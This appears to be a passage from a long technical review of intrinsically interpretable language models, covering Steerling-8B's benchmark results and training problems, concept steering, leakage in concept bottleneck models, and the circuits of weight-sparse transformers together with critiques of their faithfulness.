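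| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not included |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B is ahead of models with comparable budgets. It is ahead of the base versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but not of LLaDA, which had about the same budget as those two and is the closest match in design because it is also a masked diffusion model. Steerling-8B and LLaDA score about the same on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B does better on a set of school science questions. But LLaDA is far ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (65.9 against 46.4), and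 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (70.3 against 44.4).

Since the gap is mostly in knowledge and mathematics, the training text may explain more of it than the concept module does. The comparison cannot settle this, because the models differ in data and training schedule as well as in whether they have a concept module. Measuring how much interpretability reduces performance at this size would require a second eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

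Most of the other models' scores come from their developers, who may not all have run the tests the same way. For example, OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on the science questions and no other base model scores above 54, so it seems likely that the testing methods differed.

After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is further behind, scoring 33.6 while five peers average about 45.4. Its training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself. The lack of reinforcement learning probably does not explain the gap with LLaDA, since the team adapted its fine-tuning recipe from LLaDA's.

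The peers are also old. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and the newest, LLaDA, in February 2025. Small open models have improved considerably since then, so the comparison does not show whether an interpretable model could compete with current models.

### What went wrong in the main run

The main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 A100 processors. It finished without a breakdown, and most measurements looked healthy during training. The team noticed some warning signs but expected them to fade over time, and it identified four problems after the run ended.

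Scores on MMLU peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter, ending at 29.8 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25. The team blamed the masking schedule, which hid about 20 per cent of the tokens on average early in the run and about 80 per cent by the end, leaving the model very little context. In small tests, this schedule had looked slightly better than choosing the masking rate uniformly at random. To check the explanation, the team trained the final model on another 10 billion tokens with each schedule. The MMLU score rose to 41.6 per cent with uniform masking and fell to 28.0 per cent with heavy masking.

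The known and unknown parts of the hidden state also became entangled. Independence loss stayed low for the first two-thirds of the run, then rose sharply, peaking at about 2.7. Masking was becoming heavy while the software was replacing true concept labels with the model's own predictions more often. Madsen and colleagues think this combination caused the problem, but they infer this from the timing, and their small tests had shown no sign of the problem.

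The third problem was a shortage of mathematics and code, which made up just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens. The model scored 14.0 per cent on GSM8K and 4.9 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The team discovered these low scores only at the end of the run because its regular checks had not included either test. Finally, the model did not respond reliably to steering, and about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the team added the concepts' directions.

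The second run, of 150 billion tokens, was meant to fix all four problems. It used uniform masking, and about 31 per cent of its text was mathematics and code. Scores rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent on MMLU, from 14.0 to 44.4 on GSM8K and from 4.9 to 8.5 on HumanEval.

The entanglement needed a change to the training objective. The original independence loss adjusted only the unknown concepts, so it put no pressure on the residual to stay separate from the known ones. The team added a second term that penalises correlation between the known part and the residual. This table follows the four measures through the later stages of training:

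| Stage | Concept loss | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main run | 0.002 | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.730 |
| After second run | 0.002 | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.770 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.002 | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.810 |

The repair reduced independence loss by 19 per cent, but instruction tuning then raised it by 85 per cent, to above its peak in the main run, even though training still included the same penalty. The instruction-tuned version, the one most people would want to talk to, therefore does worst on this measure. Madsen and colleagues do not know why the loss rose, but they suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, because a question and its answer differ more than neighbouring passages of ordinary text. Larger activations could also have raised the loss without the two parts becoming more closely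 related.

### Does steering work better than asking?

To test steering, the team had the model continue a fixed prompt while adding one of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral then gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean of the two average scores, 2/(1/concept + 1/quality), is high only when both are high. For comparison, the team also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

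| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main run, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second run, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. Both scores were higher after the second run, which included steering phases, but steering in the repaired model still only about equalled prompting in the unrepaired one. The published comparison does not include prompting in the repaired model, and prompting might well have improved too. Prompting is also much easier, so steering is worth using mainly when instructions fail or an operator needs to act on one particular concept.

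The harmonic mean can also hide failures in individual texts, because it combines averages over many texts. Suppose one continuation scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 for concept and 2 for quality. Both averages are 1, so the harmonic mean is 1, although neither text is useful. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, the repaired model's score fell from 1.148 to 0.963.

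In a shorter experiment, the team trained two copies of the model on 10 billion tokens, one with the steering phases and one without. The phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed scores on the capability tests. The repaired model scored slightly lower, at 1.148, despite much longer training. Its steering phases came near the start, so part of what it learned may have faded, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

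Nguyen published an earlier evaluation in February, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering scored 0.783 for concept and 1.371 for quality, a harmonic mean of 0.997, but the evaluation did not compare it with prompting. The two evaluations used different concepts and prompts, so comparing their scores does not show how much steering improved.

### Ordinary repairs or missing theory?

Most of these repairs look like ordinary engineering, much like the work of propeller designers. A team that finds too little mathematics in its training text can add more, and a team that wants a model to respond to steering can train it to do so. For the masking schedule, the team found a likely cause, tested it with few resources and changed the design. None of this required a theory of how language models learn.

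But that approach only works if small tests reliably predict how the full-size model will behave, and here they failed twice. Heavy masking looked slightly better in small models but seriously damaged the large one, and entanglement did not show up in the small tests. The forecast of validation loss was close, but the two scaling laws' forecasts of independence loss differed by more than a factor of three. Independence loss then rose again during instruction tuning, for reasons the team could not identify. A designer who needed to guarantee a certain degree of separation in the next model would have no dependable rule for doing so.

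Steering has a weaker theoretical basis. It assumes that a direction in the hidden state represents a concept, that adding more of the direction strengthens the concept, and that adding two directions combines their effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions in common language models. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it was added. In another experiment, two directions each worked well for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated task.

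Hewitt used training to find these directions, so the experiments show that such cases exist, not that they are common. Steerling-8B was also trained with its own concept directions, though only at a single strength. An operator who uses another strength or adds several concepts at once has to test what happens. Hewitt advises expecting complicated effects from any intervention and concentrating on thorough evaluation.

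### Tests by other researchers

Outside researchers tested the released Steerling-8B model on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability without actionability*). The model flagged only 51 of the 144 hazards, and it flagged 30 per cent of the harmless cases. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, then set those concepts to fixed values to see whether the answers improved.

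On the 200 doctor-written cases, the most successful setting was, oddly, zero, which switches the hazard-related concepts off. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 and spoiled 29. The difference was not statistically significant, so choosing relevant concepts did no better than choosing at random.

This result counts against the claim that people can correct a model through its concepts, but the evidence has several limitations. Steerling-8B could barely tell hazards from harmless cases to begin with, and a concept that describes a topic cannot supply missing medical judgement. Basu and colleagues also replaced activations inside the concept module, whereas the scores in the steering table come from adding directions in earlier layers. They scored responses by searching for keywords, which missed many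 valid warnings. When they refined the scoring, another model's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because the concepts contribute almost nothing to the hidden state, citing as evidence that 99.92 per cent of the activations were below 0.01. But the remaining 0.08 per cent of 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 known concepts that the design uses for each token. The designers intended this sparsity, so it does not show that the active concepts are unimportant.

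No outside group appears to have repeated the scaling study. Guide Labs had listed no larger model or follow-up study among its posts by late November 2026. If the study trained five models at each budget, its small models took about 6 × 10²¹ operations in total, or 8 per cent of Steerling-8B's training compute. A well-funded university laboratory could probably run that much computation, but it would also need tens of billions of tokens of concept-labelled text, or more for the smaller models at the largest budget.

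## Do the named concepts mean what their labels say?

When an operator changes a concept in Steerling-8B's concept module, the logits change by the calculated amount, whatever the concept is called. The label is a separate claim about what the concept's activation responds to. Researchers have known since 2021 that a concept's score can carry much more information than its name suggests.

### Two scores that both mean yes

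Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, A and B, and one of its concepts is "has wings". Every bird in the photographs has wings. The network scores each bird of species A 0.91 and each bird of species B 0.94 on this concept. A person would read both scores as "yes", and a test of concept accuracy would mark both as correct.

The next layer can still use the difference. If it computes the logit for species B as 200 × (has wings) − 185 and fixes the logit for species A at 0, a score of 0.91 gives −3 and a score of 0.94 gives 3. After the softmax, the probability of species B is about 5 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. The model has identified the species from a feature that both species share. If a user then corrects the score to 1 for every bird, the logit becomes 15 and the model assigns them all to species B.

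Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. The true answer to "has wings?" is always yes, so it gives 0 bits of information about the species. The score gives 1 bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely species. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this measure to define two kinds of leakage. In the definitions, C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is what the model computes for it, and Y is the correct answer to the task:

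- Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). The score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). The score contains more information about another concept than the true concept does.

Both definitions compare the score with the true concept because real concepts are often related. If most birds with black caps also have white wing bars, an accurate cap score will help predict wing bars even without leakage.

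In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each concept score and found that a model could predict concepts accurately while relying on irrelevant parts of the picture. Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that when a bottleneck passes on continuous scores, the next layer can use information in them about the task or other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a later paper by Almudévar and colleagues, makes a similar criticism. The usual concept loss rewards a model for making each concept readable from its score, but does not penalise it if the score also contains other information.

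### Three ways to train a bottleneck

How much a bottleneck leaks depends partly on how its two halves, φ (picture to concepts) and ψ (concepts to answer), learn. Koh and colleagues described three options in their original paper:

- Independent training: φ learns to predict the concept labels, and ψ learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The developer joins them afterwards.
- Sequential training: φ learns first, and ψ then learns from the scores that φ produces.
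- Joint training: both learn together, minimising λ × (concept error) + (task error). The number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Joint training encourages leakage because φ can reduce the task error by putting useful information into its scores. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network. In sequential training, the task error never affects φ, but ψ can still use any pattern that happens to be in the scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. In independent training, ψ is trained only on zeros and ones, so it never learns to use the difference between scores such as 0.91 and 0.94.

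Researchers disagree about whether rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues treat models that combine rounding with independent training as free of leakage by definition. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei's finding that rounded concepts also leak, though less. The training method may explain the difference. If φ wrongly reports a black cap on every bird of one species, the rounded score still helps identify that species, but only a ψ trained on φ's output could learn to use the error.

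### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the definition of task leakage into a score for each concept:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Dividing by H(y), the total uncertainty about the answer, keeps the score between 0 and 1. For "has wings" the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A similar score measures leakage between pairs of concepts.

One of their comparisons shows why concept accuracy is a poor substitute. They trained two joint models on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both had essentially perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced every concept score with its exact true value. Because the concepts were already correct, this only turned values such as 0.94 into 1. The first model's task accuracy did not change, but the second's fell to about 33 per cent.

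Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's task leakage and the accuracy it lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure of leakage. The new scores were also close to zero for rounded, independently trained models, as they should be, unlike the older measure.

Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate leakage by training two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and another that also uses the model's scores. If the first has a loss of 0.60 nats and the second 0.45, the scores contain about 0.15 nats of information about the answer that the concepts do not. The estimates mostly followed the amount of leakage the team had built into artificial data, although a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

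Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher when λ was small and when the bottleneck used a richer format than the concepts needed. Removing some of the concepts that the task depended on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above a λ of about 10 the models often learned the task badly.

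Finally, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final step was a weighted sum but the true rule was not. For instance, if the rule is that a species has exactly one of two markings, training distorts the concept scores until a weighted sum works. This is a problem for interpretable design because the final step stays easy to read while the complexity moves into the concept scores, where a user cannot see it.

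Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept by a list of numbers that varies from picture to picture. They often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. But when researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts from a bird dataset, the models' accuracy barely changed. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the models get most of their accuracy from extra information in the lists, and they advise against using the models for high-risk decisions.

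### Accuracy without leakage

If leakage accounts for some of a bottleneck's accuracy, a fair comparison with opaque networks has to limit that leakage. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) do so by restricting how many concepts contribute to a decision, because a few scores can carry less hidden information than hundreds. They rank the concepts by contribution size and count how many are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. In the earlier bird example, the bullfinch's contributions were 2.4, 1.8 and 0.2. The two largest make up 4.2 of 4.4, or just over 95 per cent, so the count is two.

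The table gives classification accuracy when this count averages five. The last column is for the team's own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained network and has GPT-4.1 name them and label example pictures.

| Dataset | Opaque network | Best earlier bottleneck | De Santis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
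| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The earlier designs are 8 to 15 points behind the opaque networks, and the new one is 3 to 7 points behind. De Santis and colleagues found that one earlier method, which had seemed to nearly match the opaque network on birds with only one or two concepts per decision, did just as well when they replaced its concepts with random words. The method had labelled each concept only on pictures of the species its designers had assigned it to, so each concept was almost the same as a species label.

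Even without that flaw, meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions if there are enough of them. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and two concepts with arbitrary names compute a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. The next step can recover h₁ as (a + b)/2 and h₂ as (a − b)/2, then continue as the original network did. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If a network's hidden states vary in only m independent directions and its last step is linear, m random concepts are enough to reproduce its predictions exactly. High task accuracy is therefore no evidence that concepts have the right names. In De Santis's tests on birds, real concepts beat random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but the advantage had mostly disappeared by ten.

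Another proposed remedy replaces the list of concepts with ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a fixed image model writes several captions for a picture, software deletes any species names, and a text classifier predicts the species from the captions alone. Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage by construction. The classifier cannot see the pixels, but the captions' wording could still leak information about the species. An image model that recognises a bullfinch might describe it in phrases people typically use about bullfinches, even mentioning features the picture doesn't show.

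### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and the input X then contains information about the target Y that the full set of listed concepts C lacks. A model that blocks this information, I(Y; X | C), will be inaccurate.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the model retains all the useful information the concepts miss. Localisation means that each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a training loss that penalises wrong answers after every concept is set to its true value.

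He tested the idea on bird pictures, keeping only 22 of the 112 available concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with another 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3 per cent, and it predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. This was about the same as the overlap between two independently trained bottlenecks with different random starting points, which shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

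This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show how much of a decision those concepts explain. Five hundred unnamed units that contribute 0.02 each add up to 10, which would outweigh five named concepts that contribute 1 each. The extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from the unnamed units.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage can also give only a partial explanation when its concepts are incomplete. This seems right about explaining the bird, but not about explaining the model's prediction. The concepts in a leak-free bottleneck may leave out a lot about a bullfinch, but they are everything the model's final step used. An auditor might reasonably prefer such a model, but few people would want to deploy a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

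### True corrections that do harm

In the first bird example, a birdwatcher corrected a false "black cap", and the answer changed from "bullfinch" to "robin". Suppose instead that the bird is a young bullfinch, which has no black cap yet and has a brown breast that looks red in the evening light. The correction is just as true, but it now turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the model had made two errors that cancelled out and the birdwatcher corrected only one. If the birdwatcher also sets "red breast" to zero, the robin scores −0.2 and the bullfinch 0.2, and the answer is right again.

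*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that his two conditions do not prevent this problem. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount. The conditions describe what information the model's variables contain, but they do not restrict what the final step does when a correction produces a combination of concepts and unlabelled units that never occurred in training.

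The team then trained models with unlabelled units on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. Adding another loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4 per cent, and species accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

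These percentages count every increase in the average error, however small. With the first extra loss alone, the worst increase along a path averaged 0.0054. In models with neither loss, correcting every concept raised the error by 0.0198. The typical harm was therefore modest, although an average over many pictures can include serious mistakes on a few. In practice, people will usually correct only some of the concepts, since hardly anyone will check 50 for one picture or tens of thousands for a paragraph.

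### Leakage in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues recognise that a variable's label can be incomplete even when its attribution is correct. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

Steerling-8B has several of the features that Parisini and colleagues associate with leakage. Its transformer and concept module learn jointly, its activations are continuous, its final step is linear, and even 33,732 labels cannot determine the next word. Teacher forcing early in training resembled independent training, but the output step also received the rest of the hidden state, so it never had to predict from the labels alone.

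Other features should limit leakage. Each concept in Steerling-8B has a fixed embedding, so a hidden signal can only make the concept's usual contribution larger or smaller. In a concept embedding model, a concept's whole list of numbers can change from one input to the next. The unknown concepts and the residual also give other information a legitimate route to the output, so training is less likely to force it into the named concepts. The net effect of these influences has to be measured.

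The independence loss doesn't establish that the named concepts mean what their labels say, partly because it measures only linear relationships. Suppose a known concept's activation is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and an unknown concept's activation is 0 when the known one is 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Their covariance is zero, but their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The loss also compares only the combined known part with the combined unknown part, so it wouldn't detect if "tenant-landlord legal relations" carried information about another known concept, such as a formal tone.

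Makonnen's method would be a more direct test. A researcher could train one small model to predict masked words from the concept labels alone and another to predict them from the labels plus Steerling-8B's known activations. The second model's improvement over the first would be an estimate of leakage. However, this estimate would depend on the Atlas labels, which come from language models that make mistakes.

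Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of such mistakes matters more than their number. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a model learns consistent ones. If a labelling model always tags sky as "clouds", the bottleneck will learn the same confusion. Similarly, if Mistral tended to tag rent disputes as contract law, Steerling-8B could learn to activate "contract law" for them. Its predictions would match the labels, and a leakage score based on those labels would not detect the error.

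The unknown concepts raise a different problem, because nothing in training determines what they should mean. Madsen and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the instability of post-hoc explanations because every training run shares the same concept library, mask token and additive formula. That argument applies to the known concepts but not to the 101,196 unknown ones. A second run could divide the same information among them differently, so that an unknown concept for British spellings in one model had no counterpart in the next. To find out, someone would have to train at least two models from different starting points and try to match their unknown concepts. Until then, any name given to an unknown concept is best treated as describing only the model it came from.

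### Did people recognise the Atlas concepts?

Guide Labs tested whether the concepts in its library make sense to people. For each concept, the team listed the words most strongly associated with it, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "lease" is one word in 200 in the chunks labelled with the landlord concept but one in 20,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts drawn evenly from ten subject groups. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. Of 303 responses, 55 per cent were ratings of 4 or 5, meaning the person found a recognisable concept. Another 27 per cent were borderline, and in 17 per cent the person found the words incoherent or noisy.

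In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas (written by Mistral) | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar numerical summary | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

Raters preferred the Atlas name to a human-written one in about 62 per cent of paired comparisons. They clearly preferred both to the names of other concepts, so they were not just approving any plausible name.

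The comparison with human names slightly favors Atlas because Mistral had seen tags from each cluster, while the people had only a list of words. A person who had read the same tags might have done better. The second phase covered only about one in a thousand of the library's concepts. Madsen and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it does not certify every concept.

The study tested the library, not Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from text that the annotator had labelled before the model existed. The results suggest that "tenant-landlord legal relations" is probably a sensible name for a group of passages. They don't show that the model's activation for that concept rises when a text is about landlords, or that it responds to nothing else. The model's concept loss and known concept alignment test this more directly, but concept loss measures agreement with machine-made labels,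 and known concept alignment relies on Mistral's judgement of which words a concept promotes.

### Training on the explanation

This gap is relevant to the forum reader's worry that a model trained on its own interpretability measures might only look interpretable. The additive design resolves the part of that worry about whether the displayed concepts cause the output, since they are terms in the sum that produces each logit.

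The objection is stronger against the labels. The concept loss rewards activations that match Atlas's labels, but Parisini's two models of coloured shapes show that activations can match labels perfectly and still have severe leakage. Guide Labs could reply, probably correctly, that training without concept labels would hardly produce more accurate names. But a measure that training optimises is weak evidence that the training worked, so the labels need a test that played no part in it. Researchers could show people passages in which the landlord activation is high, moderate or near zero and ask whether the concept is present. They could then check whether the activation still helps to predict the masked words once those answers are known.

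## Is there an agreed architecture for interpretable models?

In Steerling-8B, people can read only the last step of the calculation, and they can read it mostly because the developers trained its concepts on labels. Other researchers make a different part of the network readable, or let the model find its own units of meaning and name them afterwards. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort these designs into five families:

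- Functional transparency: every operation has a mathematical form that people can inspect. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, are built from learned curves of one variable, which anyone can plot.
- Concept alignment: the designer ties variables inside the model to concepts people already have, as in a concept bottleneck.
- Representational decomposability: the hidden state is a combination of separate parts that a user can change independently. Backpack models build it from several "senses" of each word.
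- Explicit modularization: a router sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, so a user can see which ones handled it. MONET divides a layer into a very large number of small experts.
- Latent sparsity induction: training pushes an otherwise standard network to use few of its connections or units. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are an example.

The families overlap, as Gao, Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Steerling-8B draws on three of the five because it ties concepts to labels, separates known from unknown information and limits each token to 160 concepts. The boundary between intrinsically interpretable models and ordinary ones is also vague. Gao, Meng and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. Most neurons in an ordinary network also affect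 the output, so the definition depends on what counts as readable. Their fifth family includes gated layers such as SwiGLU, which strengthen some signals and weaken others for each input. Llama 3 uses these layers, but hardly anyone would call it interpretable.

Other writers divide the field differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the designs mainly by what is sparse (features, weights or attention) and discusses concept-based methods separately. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an independent essay, has two groups: limits on the architecture and extra terms in the training objective.

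Gao, Meng and colleagues also list five open challenges. Researchers have no accepted definition or measure of intrinsic interpretability, and they rely on substitutes such as sparsity, which does not guarantee that a unit means anything to a person. The constraints that make a model interpretable may limit what it can learn. Most designs have run only at small or moderate scale. Training is often slower and less stable. Researchers also still need a principled way to combine these designs with post-hoc tools, which could help test the designs. The survey covers work up to late 2025, and the release of Steerling-8B in February 2026 has since eased the problem of scale for one kind of design.

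### Removing most of the connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, addresses the part of the network that a concept module leaves opaque. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to every entry of the hidden state, and each connection has a weight. In the paper's sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a handful of connections and cannot easily spread one concept over many entries.

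After each training update, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute size, up to a limit, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit were two and the weights were 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, it would keep 0.9 and −1.2. The limit starts at the full number of weights and shrinks over the first half of training. The team also zeroed three quarters of the activations at each point where the model computes them.

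The models learned from Python code. To test them, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task alone. The software gives every neuron and channel a switch. Switching a part off fixes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. A search then adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task error and a penalty on the number of parts left on. It stops at the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

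Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the team switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task fell sharply.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. It uses attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer. At each position, an attention head computes a query and takes its dot product with the key of every position up to that point. The head then converts these products into proportions with a softmax and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the positions' values.

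The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query is the same positive number on every input, so the last position looks for an opening mark and copies its type.

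In an example with invented numbers, the text so far has three tokens: "print", an opening single quotation mark and "hello". The keys are 0, 1 and 0, and the query is 5. The products are 0, 5 and 0, so the opening mark gets 98.7 per cent of the attention. Its value is −1 and the other values are 0, so the head outputs −0.987 and the model closes the string with a single mark. If the opening mark were double, the output would be +0.987.

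Unlike a list of active concepts, this explanation gives the procedure by which the model gets its answer. Explanations of this kind can also predict mistakes. In another task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. The average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100. The team therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

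These are favourable cases. The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. Even the tidy quotation circuit is linked to the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 connections, and 32 of them do something else.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, mainly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100, a common processor for AI, the units built for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other units together can do about 60 trillion. Better software would recover some of the loss, but the team considers it impossible for these models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

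Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and it does not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. It mainly hopes to use them as objects of study. In an early experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their hidden states. Changing the signal for quotation type in the sparse model and mapping that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark.

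Leo Gao, the first author, later called interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but he accepts it because it makes the circuits clean. Guide Labs, by contrast, treats training a model to be interpretable as its product.

### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments in February 2026 and got similar results, but argued in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits may not reflect what the full model computes.

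An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose three neurons, a, b and c, all equal 1 after a double mark and −1 after a single one, and the model computes its answer as a + b − c. If the search keeps only b and fixes the others at their average of zero, the circuit gives the right answer every time. If we instead fix b at zero in the full model, a and c cancel, so the output is always zero and no longer distinguishes the two marks. The circuit therefore passes both of OpenAI's checks, although the model's calculation uses all three neurons.

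Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had already conceded that fixing parts at their average value is an imperfect test. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, gives each supposedly irrelevant part the values it had on other, randomly chosen text. Their circuits do not fully pass this test.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a related problem in a sparse model tested on 16 story prompts. On average, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly, and switching them off typically cut the probability of the predicted word to 12 per cent of its former value. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, but the model could still make it fairly well with that circuit switched off. The model had a second route to the same word, which someone who examined only the first circuit would miss.

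*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, which can each play different roles in many circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense models.

Dense models may also be easier to read than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as the ones a sparse autoencoder extracts. This weakens the case for a special architecture that costs hundreds of times more, although the sixteenfold difference in circuit size remains.

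### From word senses to prototypes

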